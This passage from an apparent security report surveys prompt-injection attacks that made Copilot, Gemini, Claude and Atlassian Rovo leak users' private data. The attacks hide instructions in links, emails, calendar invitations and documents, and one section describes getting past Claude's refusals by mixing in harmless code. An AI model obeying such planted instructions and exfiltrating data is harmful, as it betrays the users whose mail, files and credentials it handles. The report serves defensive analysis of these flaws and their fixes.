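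Unlike Reprompt, CoSnitch used connectors. The prompt could make Copilot search the victim's Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, and in one test Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. Copilot then encoded the data it had found, added the result to a web address and opened the address as if to summarise the page. As in ShadowLeak, the encoding was meant to defeat filters on outgoing requests.

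CoSnitch exploited a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer product, and did not by itself give access to a company's Microsoft 365 data. It could reach company data if an employee had connected a work account to Copilot Personal. Varonis introduces CoSnitch as an attack that takes data "from enterprises", which is true only in this limited sense.

The link again used parameter-to-prompt injection, but CoSnitch also included a flaw that allowed indirect injection. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot save instructions to its memory. The user received a normal summary, and the instructions applied to every later conversation until the user found and deleted them. In one example, the planted instructions made Copilot treat a known software vulnerability as harmless. Rehberger had planted memories in ChatGPT through a web page in 2024.

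Varonis' post gives no CVE number, but Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* both list CVE-2026-24301. Microsoft's advisory supports the match, since it names "Copilot Web" as the product and credits Lior Adar of Varonis. It separately credits an outside researcher and a Microsoft employee, which suggests that others found the flaw, or part of it, on their own.

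### The four reports side by side

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot Personal |
| **Entry** | Email | Link | Link | Link; web page for the memory flaw |
| **Main layer that failed** | Classifier, link filter and image rule | Check on outgoing addresses | Clean-up of the answer and image rule | Barrier to running a link's text |
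| **Way out** | Image relayed by Teams | Copilot opens an address | Image relayed by Bing | Copilot opens an address |
| **Company data** | Yes | No | Yes | Only through connected work accounts |
| **CVE** | CVE-2025-32711 | None named | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| **Severity score** | 9.3 | None found | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| **Reported** | January 2025 | 31 August 2025 | Not stated | December 2025 |
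| **Fixed** | May 2025 | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw a company should worry about. SearchLeak scored lower than CoSnitch although it exposed company files directly. Microsoft assumed the same attack difficulty for both flaws and counted the victim's click in both scores. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft recorded a high impact on integrity and availability for it and none for SearchLeak. The integrity rating fits an attack that can alter Copilot's memory, but nothing in Varonis' account obviously explains the availability rating. Neither score reflects whose data is at stake. Microsoft separately rated both flaws "critical".

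The technical category is no more helpful, because all three CVE records classify the flaw as command injection, whether the commands came in an email or a link.

### One kind of exit, two causes

In all four attacks, Copilot acted on the attacker's text with the user's authority, but they don't all need the same fix. EchoLeak worked because the model could not reliably distinguish a stranger's email from the user's request, a problem nobody has solved. The parameter-to-prompt attacks worked because Microsoft's software submitted text that the user had not written. Microsoft can prevent this by never running a link's text automatically. Requiring the user to press Enter is a weaker version of this fix, because people may not read a long prompt before approving it. Alternatively, Copilot could run the text but keep its connectors and web access off until the user types something.

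The attacks all used the same kind of sink, a request for a web address with private data in it. In the business product, the browser requested an image and a Microsoft server relayed the request. In the consumer product, Copilot opened the address itself.

Microsoft says that it looks for variants of each reported flaw, but the record only modestly supports that claim. After EchoLeak, Varonis had to find a different relay and bypass a different filter, which is consistent with Microsoft having closed the routes that Aim Labs used. But the permitted list still included a server that would fetch any address. After Reprompt, Microsoft should have checked every Copilot product that accepts text from a link, yet Enterprise Search still ran such text when Varonis tested it. Rehberger's complaint about OpenAI, that a safeguard in one product doesn't automatically extend to the next, also applies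 to Microsoft.

The sequence from Reprompt to CoSnitch is harder to judge. Microsoft received the CoSnitch report about a month before it patched Reprompt in January, so CoSnitch was not a bypass found after that patch. Both reports described ways to run a prompt from a link, and the one in the CoSnitch report stayed open until August.

OpenAI's Safe Url checks the whole address, while Copilot's image rule checks only the server. A bing.com address containing a stolen email title is not a public page, so a check on the exact address should have blocked the final request in all four attacks as published, including the two that relied on relays. An attacker would then have had to choose among ready-made addresses, which is slower.

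### ReLeak and two other ways out

In December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs after a change of ownership, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. As in EchoLeak, Copilot followed instructions in an unopened email when the user asked it for something else. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which credits the news site BleepingComputer, agree on the main points. Both are second-hand accounts, so the technical details need some caution.

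One of the attacks sent data out in an image address relayed by Bing. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, at least 55 days after Microsoft had declared SearchLeak fully mitigated in its advisory. It is unclear from the accounts whether Cato used the same Bing function as Varonis. If it did, the SearchLeak repair left the relay in place. Otherwise, Microsoft had closed only one of several such Bing functions.

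The other two attacks did not need an image. In one, Copilot saved a file to OneDrive or SharePoint that contained a link with the private data in it. The user never opened the file, but Microsoft's background processing followed the link, and the data reached Cato's server one to eight minutes after the conversation ended. A check on the addresses that Copilot opens or displays would miss this, because another Microsoft service makes the request later.

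In the remaining attack, Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to the attacker from an environment that Microsoft's documentation described as having no outbound network access. Earlier in the year, the security company Rubrik had broken out of Copilot's code environment with an attack called ChatMate, which started from a poisoned document. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* reports that the environment could not reach the internet but the machine running it could. Rubrik reported that flaw, CVE-2026-32193, in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 bounty.

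Microsoft repaired the three ReLeak routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Given the reporting dates, the first repair took between 28 and 50 days, and the other two took at least 83 days. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Cato said it knows of no real attacks. Microsoft's customers could not have found the code route by reading the documentation, which described it as closed.

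## Gemini and Google Calendar: when the connected service is itself the way out

Most of the attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot sent private data out in a request to a web address. In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an attack that instead made Google's Gemini write the data into Google Calendar, where the attacker could read it. Google cannot simply stop Gemini from writing to calendars, because people use it to add events.

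### A summary of private meetings in a new event

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, written in ordinary language. According to The Hacker News, nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about her schedule, such as whether she has any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then reads her calendar entries, including the attacker's, and follows the planted instructions to summarise all her meetings for a particular day and create a new event with the summary in its description. The victim sees only a harmless reply, which Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes as "It's a free time slot."

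Miggo says that the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar configurations, but its description, as The Hacker News quotes it, does not specify which configurations. Seeing the event would be easiest for a colleague or business partner who can already see event details on the victim's calendar. A stranger would presumably see nothing unless Gemini also added them as a guest.

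Suppose the building firm shares its staff calendars with subcontractors but marks sensitive meetings as private. One subcontractor, who is secretly helping a rival bidder, sends the employee an invitation. When she asks what she has on Tuesday, Gemini copies the notes from a private pricing meeting into an event that he can open.

In this example, Google Calendar's access controls correctly apply the firm's settings, keeping the subcontractor out of the private meeting and letting him see the new event. But Gemini can read the private meeting and write the new event, so it can copy private text to where the subcontractor can read it. Miggo's researchers therefore call the result an authorisation bypass (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

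Google confirmed the findings and mitigated the flaw. The Hacker News does not give the date of Miggo's report or describe the fix, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly Google acted or whether a similar write to another service would still work.

### Why a check on addresses does not help

OpenAI's Safe Url and Copilot's image rule both check the address a request goes to. When Gemini creates an event, Google's software writes it to Google's own servers, and the attacker later opens the calendar in the usual way. There is no unfamiliar address to check, and any allowlist of trusted services would include Google Calendar. The victim's company would also find no suspicious traffic in its network logs.

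The calendar event containing the stolen text stays in the calendar unless someone deletes it, so this attack leaves investigators more evidence than ShadowLeak did.

A calendar event can also carry far more information than a choice among public web pages, because its description can hold a summary of a day's meetings.

Other connected services have the same weakness. The security company Praetorian, quoted in The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to may become a way out for data. Whether it does depends on who can read what the model writes. OpenAI uses the same test to rank write actions in its advice on Lockdown Mode.

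### "Invitation Is All You Need"

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), published five months before Miggo's report, described 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web and on phones, and against Google Assistant. The researchers placed the attack instructions in the title of an invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared file. In tests on their own accounts, asking Gemini about upcoming meetings could lead it to delete an event, open the windows of a flat, switch on a boiler or start a Zoom call that filmed the user.

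Google had designed Gemini to contain this kind of attack. A main model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email or home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context stays private. But the orchestrator has to read each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the invitation title written by the attacker. The title instructed the orchestrator to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then start a different agent. This let a calendar invitation control the windows, which the calendar agent itself could not do.

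Stealing meeting data required an Android phone and two calendar invitations. One invitation made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's meetings, and the other made it open that address when the user said thanks. The request sent six titles to a server that logged it. Another version of the attack leaked the subject line of an email.

These two thefts used web addresses, so checking those addresses well could have stopped them. The researchers also got Gemini to add events to the calendar, but they treated this as a nuisance and rated its effect on privacy as negligible. Miggo's attack shows that this rating is too low when other people can see the new event.

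Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario by combining its impact with its likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy harms. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Five scores cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, and the sixth covers how much the victim has to do.

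| Risk rating | Scenarios before mitigation | Scenarios after mitigation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

The paper states that 73 per cent of the threats were high to critical, although its own list gives 10 of 14, or 71 per cent.

The ratings after mitigation are estimates, and they do not come from a test of Google's fixes. They assume that the developer combines several measures the researchers recommend, such as isolating agents from one another and limiting how many tools can run in sequence. The researchers then assume that an attacker would need considerable expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months. Under those assumptions the likelihood score is

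$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17$$

which is just below the limit of 1.2 for an "unlikely" attack. One extra point on any of the six factors would raise the average to 1.33, and by the paper's own matrix the six medium risks would become high again. The assumption about equipment is also doubtful. Researchers at Google DeepMind needed less than $10 to construct a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report. Several layers of defence would raise that cost, but nothing in the estimate shows that they would raise it to a cluster and months of work.

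Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers on 6 March. In a statement for the paper, dated 26 June, Google said it had introduced confirmations for sensitive actions, better handling of suspicious URLs and classifiers for planted instructions. It said it had tested these fixes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live products.

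The statement also says that Gemini had started asking for approval before potentially risky operations on Workspace data (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Google's other office services). Creating an event full of private meeting notes seems risky, yet Gemini did it without asking in Miggo's test. Google may not have counted creating an event as risky, or Miggo may have run its test before the confirmations were in place.

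### GeminiJack and company-wide search

Noma Security found the GeminiJack flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma published it in December, after Google had fixed it. The flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, a set of AI tools for companies, and Vertex AI Search, a Google Cloud platform that companies use to build their own search tools.

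The attacker hides instructions in a shared document, an email or an invitation. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of an employee who searches for the company's budgets. The assistant retrieves the planted document along with the genuine ones and follows the hidden instructions. According to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma calls the attack zero-click because a routine search triggers it. Nassi and colleagues call their own attacks "1/2-click", though these also depend on the user asking an everyday question.

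GeminiJack could reach emails, calendars and documents, while Miggo's attack took only meeting data. Noma described GeminiJack as an architectural weakness, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. The term fits because a company-wide search tool is most useful when it gathers material from every source at once, which puts outsiders' documents together with internal ones such as budgets.

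Google described its defences for the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace that same June. The description did not cover Gemini Enterprise, so customers of that product could not assume they had the same protection.

### Google's layers and the calendar write

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five defenses that Google added on top of training the model itself: classifiers, reminders to the model, removal of dangerous links, user confirmation and notices to users.

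The classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files. According to Google's help page for administrators, if Gemini finds a threat in one of several emails, it leaves that email out of its summary and tells the user that it excluded some content for security reasons. Miggo's invitation got past Google's detection because its instructions seemed plausible on their own and did harm only when combined with Gemini's permissions. A manager might well ask an assistant to summarise Tuesday's meetings and put the summary in the calendar. The classifier would have to detect that the request came from the wrong person, which the wording does not reveal.

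Google also surrounds retrieved content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in that content. It calls this technique "security thought reinforcement". Like Microsoft's Spotlighting, the technique is a probabilistic defence.

The measures against links are stricter. Gemini does not display images from external addresses, so the EchoLeak method does not work against it, according to Google. It also removes links flagged as suspicious by Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how planted instructions could make Gemini send a user's saved information and location to a website through its browsing tool, which the image protections did not cover. Tenable reported this in April 2025, and Google has since blocked it. None of these protections affects text that Gemini writes into a calendar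 event.

User confirmation is the listed layer that could have stopped Miggo's attack directly. Google's example of an action that may need approval is deleting a calendar event, which makes sense for preventing damage because a deleted event may be hard to recover. But creating an event is a greater risk to secrets, because deleting one doesn't reveal its contents to anyone.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that by April 2026 Google had put confirmation, link removal and rules on sequences of tool calls under one central policy engine. Google can change these rules through configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. A rule on sequences could, for example, stop Gemini from creating a visible event after it has read a stranger's invitation, though Gavish does not say whether Google has such a rule. He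 also mentions quick blocks on particular text patterns. These help against an attack that is already circulating, but an attacker can avoid them by rewording.

Google also generates variants of each newly discovered attack, retrains its classifiers on some of them and tests on the rest. It runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with each defence on and off. Gavish doesn't expect a final fix. He says attacks now succeed less often but gives no success rates, so customers can't tell how much protection is still missing.

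### Training against the same kind of write

Shi and colleagues did publish success rates, including for an attack much like Miggo's, eight months before Miggo's report. In their calendar test, the attacker shares an event with the user, who asks Gemini to summarise it. Text in the event is meant to make Gemini copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. A parallel test used email, and the attack was meant to make Gemini send the number to the attacker.

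The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. The examples included the email function but left out the calendar function, to test whether the training would carry over to a tool it had not covered. In the email test, the success rate of the strongest of three automated attacks fell from 99.8 per cent against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5. In the calendar test, it fell only from 100 to 94.6 per cent. The other two attacks' success rates in the calendar test fell further, from 96.8 to 59.6 per cent and from 98.6 per cent to zero. The training therefore carried over in part, but an attacker would choose the method that still works.

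A simple warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to expose private information, made a much larger difference. With it, the strongest attack in the calendar test succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent against Gemini 2.5. The disadvantage is that users sometimes want Gemini to share private information, such as a passport number for a travel booking. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning may work less well against attacks that need more than the one extra action in their test.

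These rates apply to the model alone, and Google's products have further safeguards around it. Even so, 6.2 per cent is high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. If an attacker invited 50 employees and each of them asked Gemini about the event, about three would leak their data on average.

### What a confirmation prompt has to show

Confirmation has an advantage over a classifier because the user knows what she asked for. An employee who only wanted to know whether she was free on Tuesday has good reason to refuse when Gemini proposes to create an event. But a prompt that says "Create event on Tuesday?" might look like a helpful extra, and it would not reveal the leak. To notice it, she would need to see

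- the full text that Gemini is about to write, including the description;
- who will be able to read it, with people outside the company or the original meetings clearly marked;
- whether the proposal followed from her request or from someone else's invitation.

The list of people who can open the event matters most. The summary contains the user's own meetings, so nothing in it would look foreign to her. The danger is that other people can read it. "Visible to 40 people, including 6 outside the company" is much more informative than the event's title.

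Ordinary software should produce this display from the action that Gemini is about to take. If the model writes the explanation, planted text can influence it, just as it influenced the reply about a free time slot. Users should also approve by clicking a button tied to one action. Nassi and colleagues set off their attacks with words such as "thanks", "sure" and "great", so a friendly reply in the chat is poor evidence of consent.

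Frequent approval prompts lose their effect because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose an employee gets ten approval prompts a day from Gemini, and one in a thousand is for a malicious request. She would meet an attack about once every hundred working days. She would quickly learn to approve everything without reading it, because that would be the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time. OpenAI gave the same reason for not warning users about every unfamiliar website.

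There is little direct evidence on how well user confirmation works against these attacks. Google's posts of 2025 and 2026 don't report how often users reject a malicious action, and Nassi and colleagues did not test confirmation prompts on users. They proposed a countdown with a cancel button, but left it out of their risk estimates because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

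It is better to ask the user for approval only rarely. Nassi and colleagues suggest that the software could compare what Gemini would do with and without the outside material, and ask only if the results differ. In Miggo's attack, Gemini would create an event only if it had read the invitation, so the software would ask for approval. The comparison would roughly double the computation for such requests. It would also produce some false alarms, since a user who asks Gemini to schedule whatever a client's email proposes wants the email to affect the result.

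Users can also set Google Calendar to add invitations automatically only from known senders, although Google warns that this may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. The setting would not stop an invitation from a colleague or the building firm's subcontractor, who are also the people most likely to be able to see the new event.

Google could avoid most confirmation prompts by making every event that Gemini creates private unless the user asks to share it. Planted instructions could still add unwanted events, but the attacker could not read them. Google would then need to ensure that any request to share came from the user, which it could do by putting the sharing control outside the chat.

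## Claude: reports accepted, reversed and declined

Claude can write and run small programs, for example to build a spreadsheet from a user's files. These programs run in a sandbox that by default can contact only a short list of servers. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger found that the list included Anthropic's API, the service through which outside software uses Claude. This meant that planted text could make Claude send private data through the API to an attacker's account. Anthropic first rejected his report and then accepted it. In February 2026, it declined a report from the security company LayerX about calendar events, saying that the user had chosen to install the tools involved.

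### An upload to someone else's account

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which the victim asks Claude to analyse a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document make Claude look up the victim's last conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox, and run a program that uploads the file to Anthropic. The program uses the attacker's API key, so the file goes to the attacker's Anthropic account.

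Rehberger used the default network setting, "package managers only", which lets Claude download software libraries from approved sites. The first site on the list was api.anthropic.com. As with Azure in AgentFlayer, the host was trustworthy but anyone could open an account there. A check on the full web address, like OpenAI's Safe Url, would not have helped, because every customer uploads to the same address, and the key and the stolen file travel inside the request.

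An attacker can leak far more data this way than through a choice among public pages. A single upload can hold 30 megabytes, or about 240 million bits, which would take more than 40 million requests to leak using 36 public pages.

The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused repeatedly, apparently because a document contained a readable API key. Rehberger got past the refusals by mixing in harmless code, and did not publish the exact text he used.

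### Out of scope for five days

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. An hour later he was told it was out of scope because it was a model safety issue. OpenAI had given the same reason in 2024 for closing his first report about planted memories. By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and that the closure had been a mistake in its process.

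The second decision was right. Better training might make Claude refuse more often, but the network setting let any program in the sandbox upload files to any Anthropic account, and ordinary software can prevent that. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic's documentation had already warned that planted instructions could make Claude leak data, including data from connected Google services. It advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. The feature's help page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, still gave this advice in May 2026.

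### The same exit in Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on Cowork that sent data out by the same route. Willison (2026) called the attack a creative workaround for Cowork's list of permitted domains.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files. He then uploads a Word document that he found online and believes to be a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular kind of work. The document also contains instructions in tiny white type. When he asks Cowork to analyse his files, it uploads the largest one to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The file is a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security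 numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's flaw but had not fixed it, so Cowork inherited it.

To notice the theft, the victim would have had to expand an entry labelled "Running command" and recognise an upload made with a stranger's key. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect ordinary users to spot such things. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published later, in May 2026, similarly says that a non-technical office worker shouldn't be expected to judge this kind of command. That view is hard to reconcile with the advice on the help page.

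### Hidden text in a link to Claude

This route for getting data out was still open in March 2026, when the security company Oasis Security published an attack on claude.ai, the web version of Claude. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes three flaws that the attack combined.

- A link could fill Claude's chat box with a prompt. Text inside certain HTML tags was invisible in the box, but Claude read it when the user pressed Enter.
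- The hidden text told Claude to search earlier conversations for sensitive information and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.
- An open redirect, a web address that forwards visitors to any site named in it, let an attacker's link begin with claude.com. Google checks the site name in an advertisement, so the attacker could place a search ad that appeared to lead to Claude.

The first flaw is a form of parameter-to-prompt injection, which Varonis also found in Copilot. In this case, a user who read all the visible text before pressing Enter could still approve instructions she had not seen.

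Claude is especially vulnerable to instructions that appear to come from its user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences depend on what the user seems to want, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

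### What Anthropic has fixed

When Oasis published its report on 18 March 2026, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw but not the other two. TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* also reported that fixes for those two were under way. Rehberger had reported the same data exfiltration route 144 days before Oasis published.

Without the hidden text, an attacker could still plant instructions in a document, as Rehberger had, and use the upload route if it remained open. The redirect cannot send out a user's conversations by itself, but it makes a deceptive link look trustworthy.

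The table shows the last public status of each flaw. It lists the upload route twice because claude.ai and Cowork run code in different environments.

| Flaw | Status in March 2026 | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a link to claude.ai | Fixed | Fixed |
| Upload from claude.ai to another account | Fix under way | No confirmed fix |
| Upload from Cowork to another account | Not covered by Oasis | Fixed by May 2026 |
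| Open redirect on claude.com | Fix under way | No confirmed fix |

Oasis updated its page on 27 May and still described the two remaining flaws as "currently being addressed". That wording may date from March, so it is not evidence that the flaws are still open.

Anthropic described its fix for Cowork that month. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. Anthropic added a proxy, a program that inspects the virtual machine's requests to the API and passes on only those with the token issued for that session. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key. This is essentially the rule Rehberger had proposed for claude.ai, and it does not depend on Claude recognising an attack.

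The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from an outside address. An attacker could have used such a request to relay data through Anthropic's API, much as the attacks on Copilot relayed data through Teams and Bing.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its API servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer's software. But a hostile program that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the proxy. Anthropic enforces two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms from outside the virtual machine, where they would survive such a takeover, but does not say whether either would block the upload.

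In claude.ai, the code runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic should be able to apply the same rule there, but does not say in the post that it has. Willison (2026) praised the post because companies rarely document their sandboxes well enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them. Claude.ai users still cannot tell from the post whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw Rehberger reported.

A customer with two Anthropic accounts could test whether the route is open by asking Claude in one account to upload a harmless file with the other account's key. The route is open if the file arrives in the other account, but if Claude refuses to try, the customer still won't know whether the network allows the upload.

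Because of the flaw, Anthropic now regards each entry on its allowlist as permission to use everything the destination offers, rather than just as a permitted destination. By this standard, the other sites on Claude's default list need the same scrutiny. GitHub, for instance, accepts uploads as well as downloads. Rehberger warned in 2025 that other permitted domains might allow similar attacks.

Users can also turn off the sandbox's network access. According to the help page, it is on by default for personal plans and off for Enterprise plans. The page gives conflicting defaults for Team plans, so administrators should check the switch. Anthropic says that turning off network access "eliminates this risk entirely", but a later note on the same page says that connectors can still communicate with the outside. If Claude can write to a shared service, data may still leave that way, as it did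 through Google Calendar.

### A calendar event that ran a program

LayerX published its report on Claude Desktop Extensions on 9 February 2026. These extensions are connectors that users can install with one click and run on their own computers. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI assistants to other software.

LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a demonstration in which a user asks Claude to check her latest calendar events and "take care of it". An event named "Task Management" contains plain instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. Claude reads the event through Google Calendar, then follows the instructions using an extension that can run commands, so the attacker's program runs on the user's computer.

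LayerX demonstrated remote code execution, where an outsider can run a program on the victim's machine. It did not demonstrate data theft, but extensions run outside any sandbox, so a malicious program started this way could read files and saved passwords and send them anywhere. Restrictions on the web addresses Claude may open would not apply to the program.

LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. LayerX does not say how many of those users had both a calendar connector and an extension that could run commands. The security company Geordie AI points out in *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* that Claude Desktop cannot run code when first installed, and that the user must have set up both the connector and the extension. Extensions also run with the permissions of the user's account, which are not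 always the "full system privileges" that LayerX describes.

### Whose permission counts

Anthropic declined to change the product. It told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model is a company's account of which attacks a product should withstand. LayerX said Anthropic had "decided not to fix it at this time".

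Anthropic argued that users choose which MCP servers to run and what those servers may do. It told CSO Online that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the computer's existing protections (*Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges*, 2026). It advised users to be as careful with these servers as with any other third-party software.

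This view is reasonable because someone who installs a tool for running commands wants the assistant to run them, and no supplier can make such a tool harmless. Anthropic also said that the victim must have allowed the tools to run without confirmation. LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared but does not say how it had set the permissions. If Anthropic is right, a user who had kept the confirmation prompts on could have stopped the program.

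LayerX replied that the danger comes from combining permissions. Allowing Claude both to read a calendar and to run commands that the user requests lets anyone who can add an event to the calendar try to run a program, though each permission may seem safe on its own. Users make these choices one tool at a time, and someone with ten tools cannot be expected to have considered all 90 possible routes from one tool to another.

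Roy Paz of LayerX also told CSO Online that Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's browser ask for permission before doing anything the user didn't explicitly ask for. Varonis' work on CoSnitch casts doubt on this for Copilot, which searched a connected mailbox and sent its contents out without asking.

Outside specialists disagreed too. Roy Ben Alta, a former director of AI at Meta, said that chaining actions is the whole purpose of an agent and that companies should control which extensions their staff can use. Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, answered that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released Desktop Extensions without one.

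Anthropic's own data weaken the case for relying on user approval. Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Those users are mostly developers, whereas one-click installation opens Desktop Extensions to people who know much less about what a command can do.

Anthropic's best option is to let users install powerful tools but require a fresh confirmation when text from an outsider leads Claude to run a program. A user's permission for Claude to run commands for her would then not cover commands that come from her calendar. Claude would need to track where each instruction came from, which is difficult once the text is in the model's context. Paz estimated that a repair would take weeks and require a full redesign.

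There is no sign that Anthropic has changed its mind. Anthropic said in its May post that it had moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there and some needed access to other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software a user installs and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

### Two reports filed a day apart

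Anthropic accepts reports about code that runs before the user has agreed to anything. By January 2026, researchers had reported three such flaws in Claude Code. In one, a downloaded project could run a command before the developer answered the question "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the answer. Attacks that happen after the user agrees are harder to classify.

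Anthropic's handling of two reports in July 2026 shows how uncertain that classification can be. On 23 July, the security company Forever Security reported a flaw in the browser built into Claude Desktop. Anthropic declined the report because the user had agreed to trust the project folder. Noma Security filed a report the next day, and Anthropic accepted it as valid, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. The article does not explain how the reports differed. Noma may have described a more serious variant or made a better case, or a different reviewer may have read its report.

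Gal Weizman of Forever Security objected that developers always click "Trust" because the assistant is unusable otherwise. If he is right, the click shows that they wanted to use the product, but it is little evidence that they judged the folder safe.

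## Atlassian Rovo and the problem of many connectors

Atlassian makes Jira, a ticket tracker, and Confluence, a wiki for companies' internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both, along with any other services the customer has connected, such as Slack or Microsoft 365. In the summer of 2026, two security companies published separate ways to make Rovo send this material to an outsider. Varonis' attack, RovoBlast, started from a link, and Atlassian has fixed the vulnerability. PromptArmor's attack started from a document, and neither PromptArmor nor Atlassian has publicly confirmed a fix.

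### RovoBlast

RovoBlast was another case of parameter-to-prompt, the flaw Varonis had already found in Copilot. When a signed-in user clicked the attacker's link, Rovo ran the text in the link as the user's own request. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) notes that if the attacker left the organisation's identifier out of the link, Atlassian would open the chat in the victim's default organisation. An attacker could therefore send one link to employees of many companies without knowing anything about their accounts.

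The researchers asked Rovo what it could read and which tools it had. One tool, ResearchAgent, searches the open web and can move through several websites without further instructions, and the researchers used it to send the data out. SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* reports that they demonstrated the theft of Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data.

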